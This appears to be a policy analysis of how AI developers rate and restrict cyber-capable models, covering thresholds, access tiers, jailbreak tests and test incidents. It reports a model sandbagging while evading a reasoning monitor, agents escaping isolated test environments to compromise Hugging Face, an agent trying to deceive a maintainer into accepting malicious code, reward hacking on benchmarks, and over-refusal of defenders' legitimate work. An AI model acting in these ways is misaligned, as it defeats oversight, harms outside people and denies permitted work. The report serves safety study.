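Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best tools available, because a determined attacker would look for the same advantages. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper work such as expert testing. If it has, the group also judges whether the planned safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's top leadership can accept or reject the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

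A model rated High needs safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to sell it. Cyber skill is a special concern for models still inside the company because a model that is good at hacking might escape the software that confines and monitors it, which would make every other risk from the model harder to control.

### Google DeepMind's single level

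Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one cyber threshold, "Cyber uplift level 1", which a model reaches by helping with high-impact attacks enough to add to expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The company also sets a lower alert threshold to warn it that a model may reach this level before the next full assessment. Before the company releases a model that has reached the level, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body must agree.

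No benchmark measures expected harm, which is what people ultimately care about. Google DeepMind therefore has to estimate how many attackers would use the model, what they would attack and how well defenders would respond. OpenAI's definitions describe things that testers can try, but they are less closely tied to harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company complies with Californian and European law, and its top two cyber tiers repeat the *Preparedness Framework*'s High and Critical almost word for word. The two frameworks therefore use nearly the same descriptions of skill for very different amounts of harm, since the *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harms starting at just over 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the level in the *Preparedness Framework*.

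Google DeepMind has only one cyber level, so it would give the same label to a model that barely crossed the threshold and to one far beyond it. A newsletter review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the April version of the framework an improvement on the previous one but criticized it for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

### Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold

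Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 24 February, has four capability thresholds, none of which concerns cyberattacks. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. Another covers AI systems with enough access and independence to commit serious sabotage, and the last covers AI that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. Anthropic (2026) had published three more updates by 26 May without adding a cyber threshold. It still tests its models' cyber skills and reports the results in its system cards, but under this policy no cyber result obliges it to act.

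The February version also dropped Anthropic's broader promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful companies pause while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their influence and their ability to do safety research.

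Anthropic still commits to delay under some conditions. If it has, or is about to have, a model that could double the pace of AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker.

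The argument depends on what competitors would do, and Anthropic acknowledged in February that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. In August OpenAI slowed some of its frontier training, which shows that a leading company will sometimes hold back. But that slowdown lasted weeks, and Anthropic worries about pauses long enough for others to get ahead. The stronger objection is that a promise that depends on competitors is hard to enforce, because Anthropic itself judges how far ahead it is and how safe its competitors are.

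### How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber in February 2026, and it still rated GPT-5.6 Sol at that level in the summer. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that might have qualified as Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessment, the company could not rule out that rating.

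| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decisions |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Says it cannot rule out Critical, and pauses internal work on Astra that does not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Says many Astra workloads are still paused and its largest planned training run is on hold |
| 28 August | Restarts the large training run |
| 1 September | Designates Astra as Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
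| 3 September | Begins a staged general release |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the delays partly to Astra's test results and partly to the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra but led to a two-week pause in some training. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cyber work, with wider access for defenders to follow.

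Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified the safeguards and security the model needs. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that version, pointed out that the company had not worked out its response to Critical. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But on 18 August it was still rewriting a document that mostly dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later it designated Astra using the 2025 definition.

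OpenAI tightened security and held back some work before it was sure Astra was Critical, which achieved much of what the rule was meant to do. But the formal halt never had to apply. Some development continued under stricter controls while Astra was only possibly Critical, and by the time OpenAI officially designated it Critical, the company had judged the safeguards adequate. Because the rule takes full effect only at designation, it gives a company a reason to designate late.

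### The browser and operating-system tests

Astra's scores on known flaws could not show whether it had reached the Critical threshold, which requires exploits for unknown ones. OpenAI's own security experts therefore had Astra attack a widely used, hardened browser and operating-system kernel in a laboratory. OpenAI has not named either product because some copies may still be vulnerable.

In most AI-assisted security research, a person suggests where to look and steers the model away from dead ends. Here the experts could supervise only to ensure safety and check the results. Astra got a goal, the target's source code, working copies of the software and common research tools. It could search the web and use up to 64 additional AI agents, called subagents, to work on parts of the job.

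Astra found several zero-days in the browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the sandbox. According to OpenAI, opening an HTML file was enough for the attack to run commands on the computer. The work took 29 hours. The experts then discovered that the test copy lacked some of the security protections in the official stable release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release. It succeeded after another 12 hours.

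Astra took less than 12 hours to get from an ordinary user's account to full control of the operating system. OpenAI's 1 September announcement describes a chain of several vulnerabilities, while the system card reports that Astra found several but used only one in the finished exploit. The result is serious either way, but a chain would be better evidence that Astra can get past several layers of defence.

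These tests are much closer to the definition than any benchmark score. Astra had to find the flaws itself, the targets were real, and the experts gave it no technical ideas. It did have source code, which an attacker can get for Linux or Firefox but not normally for Windows. The operating-system exploit also required an account on the machine. An attacker might get that access through a browser exploit like Astra's, but OpenAI does not report combining the two exploits.

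However, the definition requires success against "many" hardened critical systems, and these tests covered two. OpenAI also used broader evidence, including its own sandbox tests and Irregular's results, but it has not said how many systems it considers enough. Its short public explanation of Critical is looser than the framework because it replaces "hardened" with "well-protected" and "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step". The published evidence strongly supports treating Astra as Critical for safety purposes, but gives weaker support for the claim that Astra meets every part of the definition.

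### What "hardened" means

The designation seems to conflict with Irregular's outside tests, in which no attacks on "fully hardened" targets succeeded. If Critical means defeating hardened systems, it is unclear how Astra could qualify.

Irregular does not define "fully hardened" either, but its examples suggest that a target needs to be more than current and on general sale to qualify. Astra broke into the latest release of a widely used database system and altered text messages on an up-to-date phone without the required permission, and Irregular evidently did not count either as a success against a fully hardened target. Irregular also ran its browser test with the sandbox off, whereas Astra escaped the sandbox in OpenAI's test.

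"Fully hardened" may be stricter than OpenAI's "hardened" and mean, for instance, a system with protections beyond those in the ordinary product. The findings would then be compatible, since Critical does not require a model to defeat the best-protected systems. If both companies mean the same thing, the findings could differ because the tests involved different amounts of effort. OpenAI gave Astra up to 64 subagents and 41 hours in total on one browser, while Irregular does not report how long Astra spent on each target.

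On either reading, the failures in Irregular's testing do not disprove OpenAI's successes, because one working exploit proves that an attack is possible. They are, however, evidence against "many", because a model that has beaten two hardened products but failed on the hardest targets in a broad outside test may still be far from defeating hardened systems in general. OpenAI could settle much of this, without revealing any unpatched flaw, by publishing a list of the protections a target must have to count as hardened.

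### Why judgement decides

A saturated test can rule out a dangerous ability but cannot show that a model has one. Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a new model is Critical, and they give it a set of easy puzzles that a Critical model would pass 99% of the time and a weaker frontier model 90%. A pass would raise their estimate only to about 22%, while a failure would cut it to about 2%. If they instead asked for an exploit against a hardened browser, which a Critical model would produce 80% of the time and a weaker one 5%, a success would raise their estimate from 20% to 80%.

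OpenAI accepts this principle in its *Frontier Governance Framework* and relies on expert work and "holistic judgment" for the final decision. The Astra system card shows that judgement played a large part. For each of the four biology tests OpenAI uses to look for Critical ability, the card gives a score that would cause concern, and Astra scored below it on all four. On one of them, predicting how well altered viruses would package their genetic material, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. The cyber section gives no such thresholds, so outsiders cannot check whether Astra crossed one that OpenAI had set in advance.

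Companies still need to use judgement when a threshold is numerical. On a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, well below the 80% threshold. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, to avoid underestimating the model, the score rose to 90%. The same answers could therefore put Astra below or above the threshold, and OpenAI chose the more cautious conclusion that it was above.

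A low score rules out an ability only if the model tried. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, and its high cyber scores hardly suggest it was holding back on those tests. But a low score from a later model would be less reassuring than before, because OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that hid its ability.

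### Companies that grade themselves

The obvious objection to this system is that the company selling the model makes every important decision. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the safety group, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve its risk reports, and Google DeepMind relies on internal review. A company that finds its model dangerous can lose weeks of sales while its competitors catch up.

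The Astra case only partly fits that objection. OpenAI chose the top rating, Critical, even though Irregular's conclusion about fully hardened targets gave it a respectable reason to stay at High. The label may have had some commercial value, since it advertises the model's skill to security customers, but it also led to paused work and closer scrutiny.

Commercial pressure is a bigger problem at the next step, when the company decides whether its safeguards are good enough. A Critical rating did not prevent the launch, but a finding that the safeguards were inadequate would have. OpenAI judged them adequate based on an internal report and has published only a summary of it. It opened the model to customers 27 days after first saying that the model might be Critical. This does not prove that the decision was bad, but outsiders have much less evidence about the safeguards than about the model's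 skill.

All three policies also allow a company to consider what its competitors are doing. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind considers the abilities and safeguards of other public models when it estimates how much risk its own would add. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board, must approve a risk report if this kind of comparison plays a major role in it. This makes sense for a single release, because withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already available, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them.

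Defenders of self-assessment can point out that the developer has the best evidence and gets it first. OpenAI could test Astra on confidential targets, without the model's usual refusals, weeks before release. The company acted within days of the first worrying results. A regulator that had to wait for published benchmarks would have acted much later.

A cautious rating is also easier to undo than a careless release. A developer can lift restrictions if later tests show that a model is less dangerous than feared, but nobody can take back an exploit that attackers already have. This is a good reason to act on "cannot rule out" without waiting for proof. But OpenAI reported that the new security rules caused great expense and delayed its research, and warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work by defenders.

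Rating models cautiously can also make the rating less informative. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* described planning as though each new model could reach High, after scores on security puzzles rose from 27% to 76% in three months. By August 2026, High covered everything from the February model to GPT-5.6 Sol, so customers and governments could no longer learn much from the rating about which of those models was more dangerous.

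### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic and OpenAI released models with similar scores on many cyber tests under very different terms. Anthropic chose to limit Mythos Preview to partners, although it had no cyber threshold that required this. Sixteen days later OpenAI, which did have a cyber threshold, put GPT-5.5 on general sale. Pausing development was also at Anthropic's discretion, as it had made clear in a policy amendment five days before announcing Mythos Preview.

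OpenAI's rules favored releasing GPT-5.5. The model came out between two others that OpenAI treated as High, and a High rating requires effective safeguards but not a restricted launch. Neither company has to treat a model more strictly because a competitor withheld a similar one.

Mythos Preview's greater skill justified part of the difference. It was much better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits for well-defended software, which is closer to OpenAI's definition of Critical than solving puzzles is. Mythos Preview was therefore probably nearer to the Critical level, but it is unclear whether it would have reached it, partly because Anthropic's published Firefox exploit test ran with several of the browser's defences removed.

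The companies also disagreed about what safeguards could do. Anthropic waited until June to make a model of the same class generally available, once it had classifiers it trusted to block dangerous uses.

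## Restricting access and blocking misuse

A developer can limit outsiders' use of a dangerous skill by choosing who gets the model, restricting what the public version will do, or both. In April Anthropic relied entirely on choosing who got Mythos Preview. By autumn both Anthropic and OpenAI were selling a restricted model to the public and a less restricted one to people they had vetted.

### Project Glasswing

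Project Glasswing gave Mythos Preview to organizations whose software many others depend on. One repair to that software can protect every user, so a few hundred well-chosen partners can matter more than thousands of ordinary companies. The partners scanned their own code, tested finished programs without looking at the source code, and tried to break into their own systems. Anthropic expected them to share as much of what they learned as they could.

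Large companies can pay for such work, but volunteers maintain much open-source code. Besides up to $100 million in usage credits, Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source groups. According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, $2.5 million of that went to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, two open-source security organizations, and the other $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation.

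On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

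Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would need the best cyber tools, but only about 200 organizations had them through the programme. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that business customers could run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans code and suggests patches. Customers see the scan results but have no direct access to the model, so they can't direct it to attack somebody's network, and Anthropic can therefore serve many more people. The results could still help an attacker who scanned code that other people use.

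### Anthropic's three tiers

In October Anthropic replaced case-by-case selection with an application process. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, all of which include Mythos models:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations only | Organizations only |
| Work it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorized break-in tests, exploit development | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
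| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Applicants must provide more evidence for higher tiers. A lone researcher shows a government identity document and describes the work. A company's in-house red team (staff who attack their own employer's systems to find weaknesses) must also prove that the company has an established security programme and that someone with authority approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews every application for the top tier together with the US government. Glasswing members moved into that tier without reapplying.

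Applicants also have to secure their own accounts. Red Team organizations must attest to background checks, phishing-resistant logins, and devices that the organization controls. These rules matter because an attacker who stole an approved account would not need a jailbreak.

Approved users at every tier are still barred from extortion, mass destruction of data and causing physical damage, among other things. Anthropic keeps records of use by default so it can look for abuse, but some organizations have an exemption that lets them use the programme internally with no data retention. In those cases Anthropic has to rely much more on its initial vetting.

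### Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has had two tiers since August. The Blue tier gives approved users the general-purpose models without the system-level safeguards that screen cyber requests. OpenAI recommends it to most defenders for work such as code review and incident response. The Red tier adds models that OpenAI trained for security work, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

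OpenAI measured how often each option complied with advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits or bypassing a login. The ordinary Sol completed 1.5% of them, Sol with Blue access completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue made almost no difference because it removes the external screening but not the refusals that Sol learned in training. Blue could still be useful, because the test leaves out the routine defensive work it is meant for.

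The gap between 2.0% and 95.0% comes from refusals rather than skill. On ExploitBench, under the standard limit of 300 turns, Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber. For some tasks, then, Red's main benefit is fewer refusals.

Both Daybreak tiers are open to approved individuals as well as organizations, while Anthropic limits individuals to its lowest tier. OpenAI verifies users' identities, restricts and monitors what they do, and requires them to make legal statements about their work. Since 1 September, individual members have also needed a hardware security key, a physical device that prevents someone from logging in with a stolen password alone.

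### A risky request to the public version

If a user asked the June version of Fable 5 to look for vulnerabilities in a program, Anthropic's classifiers stopped it from answering because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice saying so.

The classifiers also check what the model writes, so a harmless-looking request can still trigger them partway through a reply. If they miss something, the model may decline anyway, because Anthropic trains it to refuse dangerous requests. Some attacks get past both safeguards because the attacker splits the work into small, innocent-looking pieces. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days and searches it for patterns of misuse to find these attacks.

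OpenAI also combines trained refusals, classifiers and later investigation. With GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that analyze the model's internal activity as well as its text. If OpenAI judges an account to be higher risk, Astra refuses a broader range of requests, and monitoring covers multiple conversations together.

Because Fable 5 falls back to Opus 4.8 instead of refusing, most people whose requests trigger the fallback by mistake still get a useful answer. An attacker gets at most roughly what Opus 4.8 would have provided anyway. The design works only while the weaker model is safe enough to answer such requests, and the fallback model also gets stronger with each generation.

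Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers then unlocks only requests within that margin, such as routine bug-finding, rather than dangerous work. Anthropic says the Amazon bypass that led to the June shutdown was this kind of jailbreak. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often.

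By September, Anthropic allowed people to use Fable 5.1 to search source code for vulnerabilities, though it designed the model to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5 in all other respects. The public product therefore allowed much of what the Amazon bypass had unlocked in June.

### How well the blocks hold

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, or by almost four-fifths. These figures apparently describe the models' trained refusals, so a classifier could still block some of the requests that Astra didn't refuse. If the classifier missed one in 20 of those, about 0.4% of all requests would succeed. The true figure could be higher, because wording that gets past the model may also get past the classifier.

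Attackers can also try again. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915^20). Account-level monitoring is important because 20 attempts from one account are much easier to notice than one, though an attacker can spread them over several accounts.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a public bounty produced no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in over 1,000 hours of testing. An outside partner tried single harmful requests about planning attacks, building exploits and evading defences, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. However, single requests are the easiest kind to block, and the UK's AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak on longer tasks in its brief test.

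FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, compared four developers' safeguards under the same conditions. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts, used software to recombine them, and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts. FAR.AI called an attack universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, then estimated how much an attacker with the same software would have to spend to find one.

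| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all fields; $24 for cyber alone |

The differences are too large for details of the method to explain. Sol withstood the attacks even though it refused only 59% of requests in OpenAI's tests, perhaps because OpenAI measured one layer on attacks it already knew to be difficult. FAR.AI's estimates assume an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models expert help increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. Even $14,000 is not much for a gang that demands ransoms of $500,000, but that figure is only a lower bound, and monitoring might catch the attacker first.

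FAR.AI argues that overall security depends on the most weakly safeguarded frontier model within reach, because an attacker whom one model refuses will try another. That is right if the models have similar skills. But the leaderboard measures the cost of breaking a model's safeguards, not what the model can do once they are broken. An attacker who breaks Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards for under $300 does not gain Mythos 5's skill at building exploits.

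Developers have no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, so in June the government and Anthropic ended up arguing about one demonstration. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four points: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it unlocks, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon bypass would score very low on the first point, since much weaker models could do the same.

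### What blocking costs defenders

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards interrupted fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. Most of the people affected are probably innocent. Suppose 100 of every million sessions are malicious, and the classifiers catch 99 of them but flag 4% of the harmless ones. They would flag about 40,000 harmless sessions, so only about one flag in 400 would be correct.

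Refusals of legitimate requests affect security professionals much more than other users, because their normal work looks like an attack. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many of them faced high refusal rates across frontier models. Even researchers approved for the earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber complained of persistent refusals, and the model completed only 57.3% of the requests in OpenAI's test. Anthropic warns members of its own programme that they may still be blocked from work their tier allows.

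These delays can leave real systems exposed. SpecterOps, a security company with early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, told OpenAI that in less than a day the model had solved problems that earlier models had failed to solve over several weeks of intermittent work. OpenAI chose which customers to quote, but the comment suggests that defenders can lose a lot by waiting for access.

Another complaint is that restricted access favours large firms. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Security companies compete on how quickly they find flaws, so those with early access had an advantage that rivals could not buy. The October rules make the choice of who gets access less personal, but a bank can meet requirements for certificates, background checks and managed devices more easily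 than a four-person firm can. Anthropic also doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves, which rules out an obvious business for a start-up.

There are reasons to prefer large suppliers, which can protect the most people with one fix and whose identity Anthropic can check more easily. Small testing firms can qualify for Red Team Access with a year-old business registration, two certified testers and proof of recent work. Independent researchers who develop exploits cannot get that tier, however good their record.

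Some exclusions are unrelated to an applicant's size. Anthropic also considers whether a government could compel an applicant to hand over access, and it is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A foreign defender may therefore be denied access for reasons outside its control, while the US government helps decide who gets the top tier.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

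All these controls depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove the refusals it learned, and nobody can monitor the copies or withdraw them. The value of restricting a closed model therefore depends largely on how soon an open-weight model can do the same things.

In July, AISI estimated that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months. It matched each open model with the closed models that performed most like it on 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and on its simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. On the simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of almost seven months. AISI puts less weight on the network result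 because it has fewer networks than tasks.

In their own tests, the US government's testers at CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's cyber skill matched that of Opus 4.6, and judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. GLM-5.2's safeguards did not prevent it from helping to develop exploits. In a separate evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, it refused none of the offensive cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

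In October Epoch AI estimated that open models lag the best closed models by six to seven months in cyber capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* ranks GLM-5.3 first among open models on its cyber index. The estimate is based on when the best closed model had GLM-5.3's current score on that index. The increase from AISI's July estimate of four to seven months does not show that the lag is growing, because AISI and Epoch AI used different tests and models.

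A jump at the frontier may not widen the lag between open and closed models, and any widening takes time to appear. Suppose closed models gain one point a month and open models are six months, or six points, behind. If a closed model gains an extra seven points in April, the gap in skill immediately widens to 13 points. But an open model released in June still matches the closed models of the previous December, so the measured lag is still six months.

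The open models don't reach the level from just before the jump until October. If they keep gaining one point a month, they need another seven months to match the April model, and the lag grows to 13 months. If they find a shortcut, the lag might stay near six months. AISI likewise warned that its July estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

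One shortcut is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Fable 5's classifiers try to detect and block this. Another shortcut is better training of an existing model. GLM-5.3 came out in August, about two months after GLM-5.2, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as attributing every gain to further training of the same base model.

The evidence on exploit-building is mixed. In July the open-weight Kimi K3 still completed no ExploitBench exploits, although Mythos Preview had completed many in the spring. But on 29 October Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. Starting from a fix is easier than finding a flaw, but attackers badly want this skill, and an open model had it within seven months of the April jump.

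### The defenders' head start

The argument for restricting access is that defenders can search for software flaws with the best model while attackers have only weaker ones, and can fix most of those flaws before an equally strong model is freely available. AISI calls this lag "preparation time". Anthropic made the argument for restriction in June, when it expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months.

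The argument holds only if defenders find most of the flaws that attackers would later find, and if they fix them and users install the fixes before the lag runs out. It also requires that new code add flaws more slowly than old ones disappear, and that nobody else release an equally capable model with weak safeguards in the meantime.

Timing is the hardest of these. Suppose a partner finds a flaw 30 days after getting the model, the maintainers take 60 days to publish a fix, and half of users install it within another 55 days, the pace Verizon found for flaws already under attack. Half of users are then protected 145 days after the partner got the model. If the open model arrives after six months, that leaves about 35 days to spare, but if it arrives after four months, it comes about 25 days too early. Even with the six-month lag, the other half of users are still exposed.

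Anthropic agrees that checking, disclosing and patching flaws now takes longer than finding them, and it has started to shift its support towards that work. A joint report by the Cloud Security Alliance, SANS and OWASP, cited by CyberScoop, concluded that organizations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. CyberScoop also reports that customers had used Claude Security, then running on the weaker Opus 4.8, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Faster patching like this may help defenders more than another month of restricted access.

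Rival developers can also end the head start early. GPT-5.6 Sol went on general sale in July, three months after the Mythos Preview announcement, and did better than Mythos 5 on AISI's company network. Its safeguards held in FAR.AI's tests, so its release did not simply make that skill available to attackers. An equally strong model with safeguards as weak as Grok 4.5's would have made it available for $24. The length of the head start therefore depends on when the first comparable model with weak safeguards is released, whether open or closed, rather than on the average lag.

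Some commentators think the time has already run out. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreed with a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. In Uren's reading, the agencies believe it is no longer possible to keep powerful offensive AI from malicious users. That claim was overstated in June, when the best open models were still well behind Mythos Preview at building exploits, but it was a reasonable forecast for the following year. The warning's practical advice, that organizations should prepare now, also follows from the head start argument.

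Epoch's Firefox result shows a weakness in access restrictions that a longer lag would not remove. A published fix points to the flaw, so an attacker can exploit it with a much weaker model than the one that found it. Restricting Mythos 5 therefore does little to protect users in the days between a public code change and the update that delivers it. Software makers can shorten that period by shipping security updates sooner or keeping the change private until the update is ready.

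## Running dangerous-capability tests and internal models safely

Access rules keep a dangerous model away from outsiders, but the developer and its testers still have to run it without most of those restrictions. A threshold such as OpenAI's Critical depends on the most a model can do, and if a classifier stops the model halfway through an exploit, the testers can't tell whether it could have finished. So they switch off the classifiers, use a version that rarely refuses, give it tools and a large token budget, and set it very hard problems.

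An accident is more likely during a dangerous-capability test than in ordinary use, and could do more damage, because the model has been told to attack something and lacks the protections that a customer's copy would have. A jump in skill increases the risk, because a test environment that could contain last year's models may not contain the new one.

### Two incidents in July 2026

In July OpenAI ran ExploitGym, the exploit-building benchmark, on several models in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents got past the isolation and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were mainly looking for answers to the test. Most of this was done by a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some by GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents obtained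 a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's customers were unaffected.

On 28 July, security staff at the UK's AISI noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of 122 runs had taken 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive an open-source maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was avoided only narrowly, because people were careful.

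Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The share of runs with such actions differs between the models by about 2.6 standard errors, but the runs were not independent because some agents found and reused what earlier ones had left online. The figures are weak evidence of how much more often Mythos 5 would take such actions than Sol.

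### How the agents reached real systems

AISI staff had given the agents open internet access, so the agents did not break out of anything. Staff wanted them to be able to download tools, and a human attacker would have the same access. AISI had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and says it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. It already used narrow network controls in all its other evaluations and is now building them into its cyber ranges. Staff will have to justify internet access for a test instead of granting it by default.

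OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared internal service that did. Isolating a test environment therefore also requires isolating the systems it can reach. OpenAI now runs risky code behind two separate layers of network controls and is isolating or replacing the shared services. If agents could get past each layer in one run out of 100, and the layers had no weakness in common, they would get past both in about one run out of 10,000. If both layers relied on the same faulty software, the second would add little protection.

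Anthropic had four incidents of its own, all in cyber tests built by the same outside partner. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. This false information gave Claude a reason to treat real targets as fake. A working network block would have protected those targets regardless of what Claude had been told. Anthropic then used Claude to look for similar cases in 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan of its records had flagged, and found no others as severe.

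### Tasks with no permitted solution

Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in unauthorized messages to each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Agents that reasoned for longer were also more likely to join in. Persistence helps when a task can be solved, but a model that never gives up on an impossible task has only forbidden approaches left to try.

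Some of the cheating could not have raised the agents' scores. Most of the agents already had the string they needed, but they kept going because they had read that ExploitGym's grader also checks how a model obtained it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this.

AISI had a similar problem. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve within the agent's assignment. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had everything they needed, so seemingly impossible tasks are only part of the explanation.

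Training was another cause, as OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. One agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it obtained the original through a flaw in the test setup and received a high mark for copying it. Such rewards make a model more likely to look for similar shortcuts. In one of the training runs behind the research model, this probing became more common as training went on.

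The obvious remedy is to set only solvable tasks, and AISI is adding checks that the intended route works. This is harder with a benchmark like ExploitGym, because nobody knows which of the 198 tasks are impossible, and removing all 198 would also remove the ones most likely to reveal the next jump in skill. OpenAI is therefore also training its models to ask for help or stop when a task seems broken, and rewarding them when they correctly identify one.

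### Stating the limits

AISI had not told its agents to avoid attacking through the internet or deceiving people. It had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions. The instructions seem to help a great deal. In AISI's later simulated test, ruling out the internet more explicitly cut the share of runs in which Astra made out-of-scope attacks from 12% to 0.4%.

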